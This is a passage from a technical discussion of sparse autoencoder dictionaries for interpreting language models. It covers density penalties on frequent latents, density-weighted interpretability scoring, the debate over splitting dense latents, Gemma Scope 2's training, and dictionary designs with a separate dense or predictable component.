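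The signal could have gone to at least three places. The first is a set of rarer latents that divide it by context. The encoder direction of a latent that measures a quantity along a single line can also include some rarer feature, although the latent can't be split into separate ranges of values. One latent could then track sentence position in news articles and another in recipes, with nearly the same decoder direction.

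The signal could also have become mixed into latents for other features. *Sparse but Wrong* found this kind of mixing when L0 was too low, and a strong penalty on dense latents might have a similar effect.

The dictionary may instead have left out part of the signal. Suppose an opposite pair of latents represents a quantity spread evenly between −3 and 3. Under L0 with $\lambda = 1/2$, each latent fires on a third of all tokens, and the pair leaves about 4% of the variance unreconstructed. Adding the squared term with $s = 0.1$ raises the best threshold from 1 to about 2.05. Each latent then fires on 16% of tokens, and the unreconstructed share rises to 32%.

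The small loss in reconstruction suggests that the dictionaries kept most of the signal, but it doesn't show how they represent it. To find out, researchers could train dictionaries with and without the penalty on the same activations and measure how well each reconstructs the unpenalised dictionary's dense subspace. If both reconstruct it well, researchers could then check whether the penalised dictionary does so with a few hundred latents that lie mostly inside the subspace or with small contributions from thousands of others.

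### Scoring a dictionary by its firings

The usual automated interpretability score for a dictionary is an average over its latents, which gives a latent that fires on half of all tokens no more weight than one that fires once in a million. Smith and colleagues argue that getting rid of an opaque dense latent matters more than getting rid of an opaque rare one. They therefore also weight each latent by its density. If $a_i$ is the score of latent $i$, the weighted average is

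$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, a_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The denominator is L0, so this is the average score over all firings. It indicates how well we could expect to understand the latents active on a typical token.

They illustrate the difference with a deliberately bad dictionary for an $N$-dimensional activation, in which $N$ latents reconstruct the whole activation and the rest respond to particular pairs of adjacent tokens. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so a dictionary with 131,072 latents would have 127,488 left over for token pairs. Suppose the token-pair latents score 0.9 and the other 3,584 score 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.88, even though the latents that reconstruct the activation are hard to interpret. If those 3,584 latents and one token-pair latent fire on every token, the weighted average is 0.10.

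To score a latent, the team showed a language model passages with various levels of activation, including none, and had it write an explanation. The model then used the explanation to estimate the latent's peak activation in each new passage. The score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

The ordinary averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK dictionaries scored slightly higher. The weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly all dictionaries, but for those with the squared term they began to rise again beyond a certain L0. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this rise. The absence of opaque dense latents could explain why the scores stopped falling, but not why they rose. At low L0, Gated dictionaries scored best. Denser latents tended to score lower at every sparsity level, although the penalised dictionaries still had some interpretable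 latents at the upper end of their density range.

Weighting by density is useful for judging this penalty because splitting a latent into equally opaque pieces doesn't change the result. Suppose a dictionary has an L0 of 60, and opaque dense latents that score 0.1 supply 10 of the 60 firings. If the other latents score 0.6, the weighted average is about 0.52. It stays the same if rarer latents that also score 0.1 take over those 10 firings.

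But the average can rise for reasons largely unrelated to finding the model's own features. A latent for sentence position in recipes may be easier to describe than one for sentence position in general, even if the model represents only the general one. The average also rises, to 0.6, if the dictionary drops the dense signal and uses the 10 firings for ordinary latents. A higher weighted score is therefore good evidence that people can describe more of what the dictionary does, but weak evidence that its latents match the model better.

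### The dispute over removal

A commenter on the post objected that the frequent latents might be axes of a dense subspace, or of a common feature with several dimensions. Such latents would fire often and look uninterpretable at first glance. Splitting them could then improve the dictionary's interpretability scores while moving it further from the model's features.

The commenter also called the penalty ad hoc. Standard sparsity penalties can be justified by description length, the amount of information needed to write down the activations, but the commenter saw no clear reason why the spread of densities should matter as well. A small calculation supports the objection. Recording whether a latent with density 0.4 fires takes an average of 0.97 bits per token with the most efficient code. Recording the same for four latents with density 0.1 takes 1.88 bits, or 1.77 if the code exploits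 the fact that no two of them fire together. Splitting the dense latent therefore makes the description longer unless the new latents fit the activations better, yet it reduces the squared term in the penalty.

One author replied that this kind of pathology was quite plausible. They had shared the idea because others might find it useful, and would probably have checked it further if the team were still working on dictionaries. Another author defended ad hoc training methods in general, saying that they have often worked in machine learning when the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter agreed with the principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this.

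The post already raised most of these doubts. It did not test the penalised dictionaries on tasks such as steering. It left open whether dense latents should be removed at all, since some might be meaningful and others pathological, and a penalty on frequency alone would then be too crude. It also raised the concern that splitting might amount to "sweeping the problem under the rug", and noted that the same could be happening in Gated dictionaries.

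How much this matters depends partly on what a dictionary is for. In the same discussion, one participant compared dictionaries to clustering algorithms, and the interpretability researcher Sam Marks largely agreed. Such methods can give a useful first impression of a model without finding the directions it uses. For a first impression, a few easily described fragments may be more helpful than one accurate but opaque latent, but they are much less helpful for understanding how the model tracks sentence position.

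Sun and colleagues later cited the penalty as an example of the efforts that their findings challenge. Rajamanoharan is an author of both works. The criticism is strongest for signals that the model is known to use, such as the direction of latent 14325, which affects the confidence of Gemma 2 2B's predictions. It is much weaker for the dense latents that remain unexplained, some of which Sun and colleagues suspect are noisy mixtures. They didn't train a dictionary with the penalty, so we don't know what would have happened to latent 14325. One could test this directly by replacing the residual vectors at layer 25 with a penalised dictionary's reconstructions and checking whether the model's confidence still varies as it should.

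A penalty on density doesn't have to encourage splitting. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses one based on the Hoyer measure, which compares two ways of adding up a latent's activations $z$ over $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{\lVert z-b\rVert_1/\lVert z-b\rVert_2-1}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

The measure is 0 if the latent deviates from its learned offset $b$ on only one token, and 1 if it deviates equally on all of them. With an offset of zero, a latent that fires with equal strength on a share $p$ of many tokens has a value of about $\sqrt{p}$. One latent with density 0.4 then has a value of 0.63, while four with density 0.1 have a total of 1.26, so splitting the latent raises the penalty. Because of the offset, a latent active at a constant level on 90% of tokens counts as if it had a density of 0.1. But the latents in this design respond to products of activation coordinates, so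 it is unclear how well the penalty would work in an ordinary dictionary.

### Gemma Scope 2

Despite these doubts, Google DeepMind (2025) used a density penalty to train Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of dictionaries released in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The main sparsity penalty is quadratic in a different sense, because it depends on the squared difference between L0 and a target value. It controls how many latents fire on a token, but not how evenly the firings are spread. A second penalty targets high-density latents.

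McDougall and colleagues used an aggressive version of this second penalty to eliminate all latents with density above 0.1 from the residual stream dictionaries they examined. They measured density on 50,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. Among the remaining latents in the 1-billion-parameter model, denser ones were still slightly less interpretable than rarer ones.

The absence of dense latents from Gemma Scope 2 is therefore not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense signals. To repeat Sun and colleagues' work using Gemma 3, researchers would have to train new dictionaries without the penalty, or look for groups of latents that fire moderately often and share a direction.

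The release also combines its limit on latent frequency with a method that encourages general latents. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team used a form of Matryoshka training, in which the first part of a dictionary has to reconstruct the activations without the rest. This also reduces feature absorption, where a specific latent takes over from a general one on some of its tokens. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, which introduces a different set of public dictionaries, suggests that such dictionaries should be much better at finding general, frequent concepts such as parts of speech. But a limit of 0.1 prevents a dictionary from having a latent for all content words, which make up about half of the words in edited English prose, though it allows one for all conjunctions, which make up less than 6%.

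### Dictionaries with a separate dense part

Sun and colleagues would prefer designs that reserve some capacity for dense subspaces. McDougall and colleagues included something like this in some of their transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input $x$. They added a learned linear map, called a skip connection:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

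The skip connection's linear map has no sparsity constraint, so it can reproduce the linear part of the MLP's effect on a dense signal without using latents. Skip connections improved reconstruction at a given L0.

An ordinary dictionary can't use an unrestricted map of this kind, because the dictionary has to reconstruct its own input and the map could copy that input, leaving nothing for the latents to reconstruct. The dense part therefore needs some other limit. Deng and colleagues, for example, restricted their linear channel to 24 numbers per token.

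Delisle and Tan let only the first principal component bypass the dictionary. At the same number of active latents, this reduced the reconstruction error in all other directions by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. The gain probably comes from freed capacity, because in three models a standard dictionary used about 63 of its 64 active latents to help reconstruct the first component on tokens with extremely large activations. The comparison slightly favours the bypass, which adds one number per token. With 63 active latents instead of 64, the bypass kept 99.4% of the gain in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models, including Gemma 2 2B.

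Interpretability improved less consistently. Automated scores for the most important latents rose in GPT-2, Qwen and the three Pythia models tested, but fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found that only one pair of dense latents reconstructed most of the first component, so bypassing that component would leave most of the other dense latents in place.

A different approach separates signals by how predictable they are. *Priors in Time* found that the residual vectors of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Its method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses an attention mechanism to predict part of each vector from the earlier ones. An encoder similar to that of a TopK dictionary then represents what is left, and the sparsity constraint applies only to this second part:

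$$\hat{x}_t = D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$$

Here $z_{p,t}$ is the predictable part, $z_{n,t}$ is the new part, and both use the same decoder directions $D$. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed web text about as well as the best ordinary dictionary tested. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by vector length, but by itself it explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the new part. The predictable part was therefore large but changed slowly. In stories with clear boundaries between events, the predictable parts of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event.

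This resembles the behaviour of the dense latents that follow a passage, so the predictable part may well absorb their signal. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators that refine a picture over many steps. It uses a linear model to predict each step's activations from the previous step's, then trains one sparse dictionary on the prediction errors. In both methods, the sparse latents no longer have to repeatedly represent information that hasn't changed.

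Luo and colleagues instead gave each latent its own memory, after finding that past activations can help reconstruct later residual vectors. A latent with a long memory can keep contributing to the reconstruction after it stops firing, so it could represent a dense signal while having a low density.

However, a signal can be dense without being slow. Content words alternate with function words every few tokens, so a latent that tracks the difference switches on and off quickly. A method that separates out slow signals would leave much of this signal to the sparse latents, and one of them could still become dense. The linear channel doesn't have this limitation, because it can carry any signal in its 24-dimensional subspace, however quickly the signal changes.

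But researchers can't identify the signals from the channel's 24 numbers alone, because the channel has no preferred axes. They still have to compare its contents with candidates such as sentence position or output entropy, and then intervene on the directions they find.
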